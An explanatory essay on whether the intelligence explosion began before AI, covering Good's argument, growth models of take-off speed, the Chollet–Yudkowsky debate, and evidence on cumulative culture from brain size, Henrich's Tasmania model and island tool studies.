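# Whether the intelligence explosion began before AI, and how take-off speed is defined and measured

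## What an intelligence explosion and a take-off are

An intelligence explosion is a process in which greater intelligence produces still greater intelligence. People usually picture it as a future event in which machines learn to design better machines, which design better ones in turn, until machines quickly come to far exceed human ability. Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability, or from a modest influence on the world to a far greater one. Both ideas are older than the AI systems that made them topical, and both rest on a little mathematics about growth.

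### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the intelligence explosion its name. His short essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) contains an early version of the argument. Good thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but giving it the potential of the baby Newton would add only a small percentage to that cost. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and "ask it to design a far more economical and larger machine". Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

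The most quoted version came three years later, in Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Many quotations stop there. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in his essay *Technological Singularity*, quotes the rest of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under ...".

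Good did not spell out the step that creates the feedback loop. If the first machine can design a better one, the better one is also better at designing, so the process can repeat. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes this as a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on. The current term is recursive self-improvement, which means that AI systems do part or all of the research that produces their successors.

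Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because even if machines can design better machines, each might improve on the last by less and less. His conclusion depends on what the philosopher David Chalmers later called the proportionality thesis: a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats this as a question about returns on investment and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. The reaction depended on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced, and would die away if that number was below one. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a control rod until the number reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down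 28 minutes later. That allowed time for fourteen doublings, so a return only just above one could produce a roughly 16,000-fold increase.

Yudkowsky uses the pile as an illustration and says he is not arguing by analogy. Machine intelligence could fizzle if each further gain in performance required exponentially more computing power, as it does for many problems in computer science. It could also grow steadily, with AI taking over more of the world's mental work and economic growth rising gradually. Or it could explode, because an AI can use its gains to build itself a larger or faster "brain", which no human inventor has been able to do. Good's argument does not establish which of these is right, so someone has to find out what the returns are.

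Yudkowsky also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson modelled a world in which computers run copies of scanned human brains, and found that the economy would double within months, even though nothing in the model is smarter than a person. Very fast growth in output alone is therefore weak evidence that minds are improving themselves.

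### Three meanings of "singularity"

People often call the intelligence explosion "the singularity", which has caused much confusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to clear it up in a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI. He distinguished three ideas that share the name, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

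Accelerating change is the idea that technological change feeds on itself, so it is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. In its strong form, the idea is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict when new technologies will be invented. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, its best-known advocate, has predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045.

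The event horizon is Vinge's idea and the original meaning of "singularity". The idea is that humans have been the cleverest beings on the planet for about a hundred thousand years, and once something cleverer exists, the future will differ in kind from the past. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all, just as nobody can predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing chess as well as it does.

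The intelligence explosion is the feedback loop Good described. The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that can improve on human intelligence closes the loop. The strong claim adds that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, and that progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that most of the strong claims contradict one another. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 is predicting something that no one can predict if the event horizon claim is true, and is also assuming that smarter-than-human designers would not change the trend.

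The distinction has become useful again because during 2026 several people who run AI companies began saying in public that the singularity has begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects the statements. Elon Musk said so in January and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in July, and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark told the International Monetary Fund the same in October. The founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world had entered it "as of January 1st". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and spoke of "the foothills". Most of these people have a commercial interest in the claim, but they also see unreleased systems. Some of the evidence is public. In October, OpenAI posted 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 open problems in mathematics.

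Sceptics tend to answer a different question. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answers no, because AI cannot yet make itself smarter. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, from August, likewise reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Clark's singularity is the point at which AI speeds science up beyond what people can easily follow, which is close to accelerating change. The sceptics deny that Good's loop has closed, so they and Clark could both be right. Altman's version is harder to test than either, because he expects the transition to unfold gradually while daily life still feels normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) observes that, on this view, each new AI capability may count as another sign that the change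 has arrived.

### How growth feeds on itself

A feedback loop does not have to speed up. Money in a savings account earns interest on its interest and still doubles at a steady pace. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that a loop accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before, even though it adds twice as much.

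Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, so the doubling time shrinks. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth in which the amount added per unit of time is proportional to the quantity's current size raised to a power greater than one. If this continued without limit, the quantity would reach infinity in a finite time.

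Two hypothetical quantities both start at 1 and double over the first 20 years. The first continues to double every 20 years, while the second's doubling time halves after each doubling.

| Size reached | Exponential: years for this doubling | Exponential: total years | Hyperbolic: years for this doubling | Hyperbolic: total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
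| 8 | 20 | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| 16 | 20 | 80 | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 20 | 100 | 1.25 | 38.75 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 200 | 0.04 | 39.96 |

The sum 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on approaches 40 but never exceeds it, so the hyperbolic quantity doubles infinitely many times before year 40. Its tenth doubling takes two weeks. The exponential quantity has only reached 4 by year 40. But the two quantities are equal in year 20, so someone who had measured them only at the start and in that year could not tell which was which.

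One equation covers both columns and a good deal else:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is whatever is growing, such as technology or the capability of an AI system, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r sets how strongly the current level of A affects its further growth, and the type of growth depends on whether r is below, at or above 1.

When r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed of growth. A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls, so each doubling takes longer than the last. At r = 0 there is no feedback and A rises in a straight line. At r = ½ it eventually grows in proportion to the square of time. Growth is exponential when r is exactly 1 and hyperbolic when r is above 1. Under the equation, hyperbolic growth makes A infinite at a finite date.

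Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r = 2 that factor is one half, which produces the hyperbolic columns of the table. With r = 1.5 it is about 0.71, so if the first doubling takes 20 years, the quantity reaches infinity after about 68 years, compared with 40 years when r = 2.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff applied the same pattern to AI in 1985, in a toy model that Ord retells. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI programs take over the research behind this. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. The total time approaches four years, even if the doublings continue forever.

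Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. He treats the date when the model reaches infinity as physicists treat a singularity in their equations, as a sign that the model must fail before then and that something it left out must take over. Exponential growth has the same limitation. Animals in a new habitat multiply exponentially until they run short of food, and then their growth levels off, forming an S-shaped curve. A hyperbola can likewise be a good description for a while. Because so much of its growth falls in the last few years before that date, a model that holds only for a short time could still hold across an enormous range of capability.

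The power law is used for convenience. Other equations also give growth faster than any exponential, but without ever becoming infinite. Growth also depends heavily on the generation time, which is how long one pass through the feedback loop takes.

### Take-off and why its speed matters

The word take-off came to mean the period in which all this would happen. Fortune (2025) defines it as the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and notes that people argue over "slow" and "fast" versions. Other writers leave self-improvement out of the definition and use calendar time or the growth of the world economy instead. It helps to distinguish the period from the mechanism, because human researchers could produce a very fast take-off on their own if they made a large enough advance, and a loop of self-improving machines could start so gradually that few people noticed.

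Take-off speed matters mainly because it affects what people can do while AI is improving. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers, describes a slow case in which some people remain cleverer than the machines for fifty years after AI reaches the level of an average human. That would leave time to work alongside the systems, test them repeatedly, and build institutions around them. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports on a white paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, and the chief scientist of OpenAI. The white paper describes a fast case in which a year's worth of advances arrives within weeks, leaving governments little time to prepare or respond. It also calls an intelligence explosion far from certain, because shortages of computing power, slow training runs or diminishing returns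 could prevent one.

One danger is that safety research falls behind, which Ord argues will happen if AI research speeds up and safety research does not. Larger jumps in capability between released models would also remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Neither danger requires hyperbolic growth. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, a decade of progress would happen every year.

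The word "explosion" tends to hide two important questions, which are when the process began and what "fast" means. In Good's argument, it starts with the first ultraintelligent machine, while Stripe's founders date it to New Year's Day 2026. The forum post *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* holds that a "slow rolling singularity" was already under way when the post appeared, and dates the point of no return to between the mid-2010s and the early 2020s. Accelerating change has no obvious starting date, since people were using their inventions to make further inventions long before computers. "Fast" can mean few years on the calendar, a steep rise in world output, or a sharp break with the previous trend.

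## The argument that the explosion began before AI

Some writers think that the intelligence explosion started long ago and that AI is its latest stage. None of them sets the argument out step by step, but their versions share four premises:

1. What matters in an intelligence explosion is a system that improves its own means of thinking. The system does not have to be a machine.
2. People, together with their languages, tools and institutions, are such a system.
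3. The capacity of that system has grown at a rising rate.
4. AI continues this growth and does not start a new process.

If all four are true, the explosion is already under way. Some writers also conclude that AI will bring no sudden change. Others accept that humanity improves itself but draw different conclusions, including that no explosion will ever happen.

### Versions of the argument

Tim Tyler's *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* makes this argument most directly. Tyler thinks Good defined the concept badly, because requiring an ultraintelligent machine before the explosion can begin does not "carve nature at the joints". In Tyler's view, the process only needs an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, and people and machines working together are such a system. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and programs already reorganise other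 programs, find errors in them, and translate high-level languages into machine code. Because machines take over this work bit by bit, Tyler expects people to review all machine-written code at first and then check it less and less often until they drop out.

If the definition doesn't require a machine, the explosion can be dated much earlier. Tyler dates it to the first brains, because a brain lets an animal simulate an action before risking it. The process sped up when animals began to choose mates intelligently, and again when they could pass on behaviour without genes. Tools, networks and the internet accelerated it further. As evidence, Tyler quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every fifteen million years since the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 550 million years ago.

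Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe several earlier intelligence explosions, each of which produced a new social unit of thinking. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let knowledge accumulate without anyone having to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let groups coordinate for longer than any one member's working life. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They regard large language models, which developers train on the written record of this history, as the next step. They therefore expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and think the familiar picture of one giant mind is almost certainly wrong.

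The engineer Eric Drexler makes a narrower version of this argument. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018) describes AI technology as a whole improving as developers automate one research task after another and use each advance in further research. This differs from the usual picture of recursive self-improvement, in which a single AI agent rewrites itself. Drexler said that this broader process was already happening, and pointed to AI systems that had become better than human specialists at designing neural networks. Because his claim concerns AI technology, it supports a starting date in recent decades, but not one as early as the first brains.

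The economist Robin Hanson made a more general form of the argument in a 2008 post, which he and Yudkowsky reprinted in a book of their debate. Hanson argued that growth comes partly from cycles in which tools of one type help people improve a second type, which helps them improve a third, which helps them improve the first. Sometimes, he argued, a set of tools happens to meet conditions that especially favour mutual improvement. On this view, self-improvement is an ordinary feature of economies and is usually not explosive.

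### Can a civilisation count as a mind?

The second premise treats humanity as a single thinking system. An obvious objection is that people's intelligence combines rather badly. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people who coordinated through an online forum, led by four chess masters. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky concludes from this game that large numbers of human brains do not add up to much more than one good one, presumably because speech connects them so slowly. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days without studying human games and surpassed everything that generations of players had worked out together.

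But these are both games with fixed rules and a clear winner. A Go program can generate all the experience it needs by playing itself, whereas much of what a civilisation knows came from experiments and accidents that no one person could repeat. AlphaGo Zero was also built by a team that relied on chips, software and mathematics from thousands of other people. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, call humanity a superorganism whose intelligence is already superhuman, because its members divide the mental work among themselves. Even if this is inefficient, the premise requires only that groups can do things no member could do alone and that they get better at it over time. Both claims should be judged by the evidence on cumulative culture.

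Evans and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that this reasoning often reads like a debate between several people who question and correct one another. Rewarding a model only for correct answers increases this behaviour. The researchers then primed and amplified these debates, and concluded that the debates account for the models' advantage on hard problems. The finding supports the idea that good reasoning has a social structure. It is weaker evidence for the forecast that the next explosion will involve all of society, because the debate takes place within one model. Such debates run at the speed of a computer, so an explosion that relied on them could still be very abrupt.

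Evans and colleagues write that none of the earlier intelligence explosions was an upgrade to individual brains, but their first example is primates, whose brains did grow. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe a feedback loop in which our ancestors could form larger societies only by growing brains that could model other people, so brains and groups grew together. This makes one of the handful of cases doubtful, and together they are little evidence for a forecast.

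### Chollet's case for linear progress

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming tools, accepts that civilisation improves itself and concludes that there will be no explosion. In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in tools and culture. This larger system has been improving itself for thousands of years, and in his view its progress has been roughly linear. He expects AI to contribute to it in the same way as earlier inventions did.

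Chollet had given his reasons five years earlier, in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He pointed out that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years during the twentieth century. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960. Yet physicists did not understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and progress in those years may even have been slightly slower than in the 50 years before. His explanation is that the first people to enter a field make the discoveries that are both important and easy, which leaves harder and less important ones for everyone else.

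He illustrated this with a small simulation. A field contains a fixed number of possible discoveries, say 100, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, all able to put in the same amount of effort, and each makes the combination of remaining discoveries with the greatest total impact within that limit. Averaged over 100 trials, the first researcher's discoveries had a total impact of 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline, but the figures do not quite fit that description, since the first drop is 61% and the second only 21%. They do show how quickly the best opportunities disappear.

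Chollet imagined an AI that does AI research and builds every discovery into itself. Each discovery makes it faster, so the next one takes less time. But he also assumed that each discovery is less valuable than the last by a constant factor. The sum of the shrinking gains approaches a fixed limit, and so does the AI's speed. It ends up making discoveries at a steady pace while their value falls towards zero.

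This outcome depends almost entirely on assuming a limited stock of discoveries whose value falls by a constant factor. Chollet acknowledged that with an unlimited stock, progress would be proportional to effort, and that even with a limited one, growth could look exponential for a while. He had not tested the model against data, although he later added a note that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supports his view of science.

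Milder assumptions can also prevent an explosion. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers a machine whose speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. After a time T, its intelligence has grown roughly in proportion to T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Each improvement helps the machine make the next one, but the help is too small to matter much.

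Chollet's critics answer that progress has not been linear. Yudkowsky says a glance at world output shows this, and Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, adds that output per person has also curved steeply upwards, so population growth cannot be the only cause. But both are talking about production, while Chollet is talking about discoveries. Yudkowsky mostly agrees with Chollet that discoveries have come at a linear pace in recent history. He blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to find inside a single AI. He may be right, but he gives no evidence for this in his reply.

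I think Chollet's own figures provide a better answer.

Chollet counts scientists and computers as inputs to progress, but if civilisation is the system that improves itself, they are part of that system. A civilisation with ten times as many scientists and far faster computers has a greater capacity to think, even if each new result in physics takes more work than the last. Capacity can grow exponentially while discoveries arrive at a steady rate. Whether discoveries speed up depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the problems get harder. Crivello points out that people can make a million copies of a capable AI, which they cannot do with a brilliant scientist. Chollet's own model predicts faster than linear progress if resources grow fast enough.

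One of his examples has also become harder to defend. In 2017 he wrote that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920, but AI systems have since begun to solve open problems in the field.

None of this establishes the third premise, which requires superexponential growth. Moravec's nervous systems had a steady doubling time of fifteen million years, which is only exponential growth, and the critics also appeal only to exponential growth. The long-run figures for population and world output are the best place to look for superexponential growth.

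### Human brains stayed the same

Yudkowsky disputes the fourth premise, that AI only continues the old process. He accepts that farming, science and computers all produced gains that compounded. But people could not use those gains to improve their own brains, as an AI could, so he expects an AI's growth to be much faster than humanity's. He thinks people who call civilisation "self-improving" are using the term for any positive feedback loop. A nuclear bomb also contains such a loop, and its speed is what matters to people nearby.

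Tyler answers that the designer has improved even though the brain has not, because networks of people and machines design today's computers, and both keep improving. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, whose engineers use computers to design faster chips, which give them more powerful computers for designing the next chips. Despite this loop, Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got larger. Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly began writing better software, they would soon run short of chips and energy, and the whole economy would have to expand to supply them. In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet makes the same point about self-improving systems in general, arguing that when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

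Intel is an imperfect test because its chips never made its engineers think faster. Yudkowsky imagines speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold while giving them ordinary computers and no new physical experiments. He guesses that progress might then be only 50 times faster. Bottlenecks alone do not rule out much faster progress, because they could remove most of a very large speed-up and still leave a large one.

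Tyler also expects no sudden acceleration when people finally leave the loop, since machines will be doing most of the work by then. But suppose machines do their share of a project almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. The project then runs twice as fast when people do half of the work, ten times as fast when they do a tenth, and a hundred times as fast when they do a hundredth. So even if machines take over at a steady pace, most of the acceleration can come at the end, unless something else, such as the supply of chips, limits the project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up AI development but that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived. That is consistent with both Tyler's account of a gradual handover and a sharp acceleration later.

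### Discovery or redefinition?

Much of the argument consists of redefining the intelligence explosion. Good defined it by a machine that did not exist, so he could have agreed with everything Tyler says about compilers and chip design and still said that the explosion had not begun. Tyler dates the start earlier because he uses a wider definition, which the historical facts do not require.

A new definition can be useful if it groups things that behave alike, but Tyler's is probably too wide to do that. By the end of the essay, the intelligence explosion is part of a "technology explosion", which Tyler calls another name for evolution. If brains, mate choice and the internet are all stages of one process, AI will be one too, whether its abilities double every ten years or every week, so no measurement of AI progress could count against the claim that the explosion began before AI.

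More specific versions of the argument can be tested. Archaeologists could undermine the third premise by showing that human technique didn't improve for most of the past hundred thousand years, or that people lost skills as often as they gained them. Evans and colleagues would be wrong about the next explosion if one system improved itself through several generations, with little help from people or other AIs, and pulled far ahead of everyone else. If AI progress stalled whenever people stopped contributing, that would be good evidence that people and machines had been making the improvements together all along.

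### Having precursors does not rule out a break

People often confuse a weak claim with a strong one here. The weak claim is that people and their tools formed feedback loops long before AI, and that AI grew out of them. The strong claim is that AI will therefore bring no break in the trend. Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim, and Yudkowsky grants that the world is full of positive feedback loops. But Chollet moves from the weak claim to the strong one when he writes that the loop has been running for a long time and that better brains "will not qualitatively affect it". Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning "precedented, therefore harmless". He parodies it with someone who argues that society could cope with a supernova because it has coped with hydrogen bombs.

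Fermi's reactor shows why the inference fails. Its neutron count doubled every two minutes, but only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, each neutron would have produced an average of 0.9946 new ones, and the reaction would have died away. If each neutron had produced an average of 1.0006 immediate ones, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster. This faster growth would have involved the same bricks and physics, in a reaction already under way. Someone who had only extended the curve of the neutron count would have had no warning of it.

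Tyler's own evidence contains an even larger change of speed. In the passage that Tyler quotes, Moravec compares the fifteen-million-year doubling time of nervous systems with that of robot controllers, which double in processing power every year or two, roughly ten million times as fast. If both belong to one continuous process, we can infer almost nothing about the speed of the next stage from the fact that it belongs to that process too.

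One can accept the long history and still expect a break. Crivello does both, writing that we are already living in the singularity and that the first AI to surpass human intelligence would set off an explosion. Vinding doubts that an explosion is coming, but agrees that the growth rate of the world economy has risen rapidly before. He bases his doubts on recent trends in economic growth and computer hardware, which are the right kind of evidence for the strong claim. Defending that claim requires showing that chip factories, power stations and slow experiments will still limit the speed of progress after AI has taken over the thinking.

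## How human cognitive capacity has grown since modern humans appeared

If an intelligence explosion was under way before computers existed, human cognitive capacity must have been growing at a rising rate. The growth could have come from changes in individual brains, from shared knowledge, or from the number of minds and the connections between them. Modern humans, *Homo sapiens*, appeared about 300,000 years ago, but part of the growth began much earlier, in other species.

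### Larger brains, then smaller ones

Brains grew in bursts. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped skull volumes from the human lineage into 100,000-year intervals and found four phases. Brain size hardly changed between 3.2 and 2 million years ago, increased until 1.5 million years ago, hardly changed again until 700,000 years ago, and then increased until about 10,000 years ago. In *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023) also describe the growth as irregular, and say it happened separately in at least three lineages.

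Some other human lineages had much smaller brains. *Homo naledi*, a South African species that lived at the same time as the Neanderthals and perhaps the first modern humans, had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Modern human brains measure about 1,350 to 1,500 cubic centimetres.

Human brains have become smaller since modern humans appeared. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the decline over the last 10,000 years at about 10%, or 100 to 150 millilitres. The cause is unclear. *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, from 2025, describes an evolutionary model that also produces a decline, but of only about 20 grams and starting about 180,000 years ago. Volume is a crude measure of ability, and a smaller brain may work just as well.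 People invented farming, writing and computers during the same 10,000 years, so bigger brains cannot explain those inventions.

### The ratchet and the collective brain

Shared knowledge is a better candidate. Many animals learn traditions from one another, but these rarely build up. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues explained why human traditions do build up by what they called the ratchet effect. People copy one another accurately enough to preserve an improvement, so the next person can start from it and add another. Over many generations this produces cumulative culture, which *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* defines as behaviour that no one person could invent alone.

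A stone-tipped spear is an early example. The maker has to prepare a shaft, a point and usually an adhesive, then join them. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* notes that this is extremely difficult to learn just by watching, and treats it as a technique that people developed over several generations.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna describe a connected population as a collective brain, in which ideas spread, combine and improve, and an invention depends on any one inventor about as little as a thought depends on any one neuron. In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), they argue that the rate of innovation depends on how many people learn from one another, how accurately they do so, and how much their ideas and methods vary. People can improve solutions by copying selectively, even without understanding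 why the solutions work, according to experiments cited in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*.

Muthukrishna and Henrich think the collective brain also makes its members cleverer, and use this to explain the rise in IQ scores. Average scores rose by roughly three points per decade in many industrial countries during the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. A rise of thirty points, or two standard deviations, in a century is much too fast to be genetic. It suggests that a culture can improve how people think without altering the brains they are born with.

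The rise of two standard deviations in IQ scores, known as the Flynn effect, was uneven across skills. Gains were largest on abstract puzzles and much smaller in vocabulary and arithmetic, so longer schooling and more practice with abstract problems probably account for much of the rise. The trend cannot be very old, because at three points per decade, the average person in 1600 would have scored eight standard deviations below the average person in 2000. Scores have levelled off or fallen in several rich countries, including Norway and Denmark, so the rise seems to have lasted about a century.

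### How a population can lose a skill

A ratchet can slip. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model to show when this happens. A population contains N people who learn from one another, and each has some level of skill at, say, making nets. The model then repeats three steps:

1. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person.
2. Most people end up worse than that expert, typically by an amount α, because they misunderstand, forget or have bad luck.
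3. Results vary, by an amount that depends on β, so a few people surpass the expert through a lucky mistake or an experiment. The best of them becomes the new expert.

The average copier ends up α − 0.577β below the expert. In a population of N people, the expert is on average β ln N above the mean, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone exceptional. Average skill therefore changes in each generation by

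Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

It rises only if the expert's lead is greater than the copying loss, which requires

N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. Each increase of one in this ratio multiplies the minimum population by about 2.7. Henrich uses the formula to show how a fall from 4,000 to 1,000 learners affects skills of different difficulty.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Minimum number of learners | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
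|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 80 | +3.9β | +2.5β |
| 7 | about 620 | +1.9β | +0.5β |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.9β | −0.5β |

With the same fall in population, easy skills keep improving, though more slowly, while the hardest skill decays. The decay eventually stops when people settle for a simpler technique that they can pass on reliably. It helps if people make different mistakes, because the next generation then has more to choose from and can correct one person's mistake by copying someone else.

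Henrich's model does not produce an ancient explosion by itself. If the population stays constant, skill rises by the same amount in every generation. Doubling the population adds only about 0.7β to that gain, whether the population starts at a thousand or a million. Even if the population doubles at regular intervals, skill eventually grows in proportion to the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth. Skill has no natural unit, so a modest gain on Henrich's scale could still greatly increase the food supply. For explosive growth, better skills would also have to increase the population, and the model leaves this feedback out.

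### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, by Henrich's count. Aboriginal people across the strait in Australia had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and spear-throwers.

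The archaeological record suggests that some skills disappeared in Tasmania. Rocky Cape had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanished about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared from sites across the island at about the same time, although one archaeologist has suggested that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals. Stone tools became smaller and finer. Henrich's model predicts this mixture when a population shrinks. He estimated that only about 800 Tasmanians were learning any given skill from one another.

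The Ona and Yahgan peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar climate and hunted similar animals, but they made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process that needed seven tools. A cold climate is therefore not a convincing alternative explanation. The Ona and Yahgan population was at least twice as large, and they exchanged techniques with groups further north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disputed nearly all of this. They argued that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface, which is easier than making the baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters that Tasmanians kept producing. If losing learners destroyed the hardest skills first, the bone points should have outlasted the canoes. Much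 of the contrast with Australia may also come from tools that Tasmanians never had, rather than tools they forgot how to make.

Vaesen and colleagues also criticized the model, arguing that population size need not affect skill if children learn only from their parents or copy whatever most people do. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper covers the case in which people learn mostly from their parents. If learners copy the best person some of the time, all changes are slower, but the minimum population stays the same. They also cited field studies showing that people do this, such as Aka foragers in central Africa who learn from great hunters. This answers the objection about parents but does not resolve the dispute over the Tasmanian example, which they left for a separate paper. Tasmania remains a plausible case of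 loss, but the evidence that a smaller population caused it is weak.

### Testing the effect of numbers

Islands make a better test than continents because researchers can estimate both how many people lived there and how much contact they had with others. Kline and Boyd's *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) compared ten island societies around the time of early European contact and found that smaller populations had simpler tools for fishing and gathering seafood. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had about 250 times as many people but only five to six times as many kinds of tool. If the relationship is causal, each additional person added far less to the number of tools as the population grew.

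Collard and colleagues' *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found a similar pattern in 40 farming and herding groups. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts. Hunter-gatherers do not show this pattern. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause. Only two found an effect of population, and four found that only the riskiness of the environment mattered.

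Henrich and colleagues object that these studies used census figures, whereas the theory concerns everyone who shares information. A band of fifty people may learn from thousands of neighbours. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since nobody can count the contacts of most past populations. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, add that several of the negative studies reuse the same data. They also argue that a risky environment creates a need for specialised tools, while the number of learners limits what people can maintain. In farming societies, the correlation could arise without Henrich's mechanism, because large societies have specialists, who get more practice.

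Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes an experiment that controlled who could learn from whom. Maxime Derex and colleagues divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video showing how to draw an arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net. A computer game then scored his designs over 15 rounds, and after each round he could see his teammates' designs and scores. Most students started with worse tools than those in the video. In groups of 8 and 16, the final tools were at least as good as the video's. Groups of 16 did no better than groups of 8, so the benefit of larger groups may level off quickly.

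Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups performed worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered that their method assumed students acted independently of their teammates. Individuals in larger groups were slightly more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant. A large group could still preserve the skill more often because it was more likely to contain at least one person who kept using it. This is close to how group size helps in Henrich's model, and it does not require anyone to become more capable.

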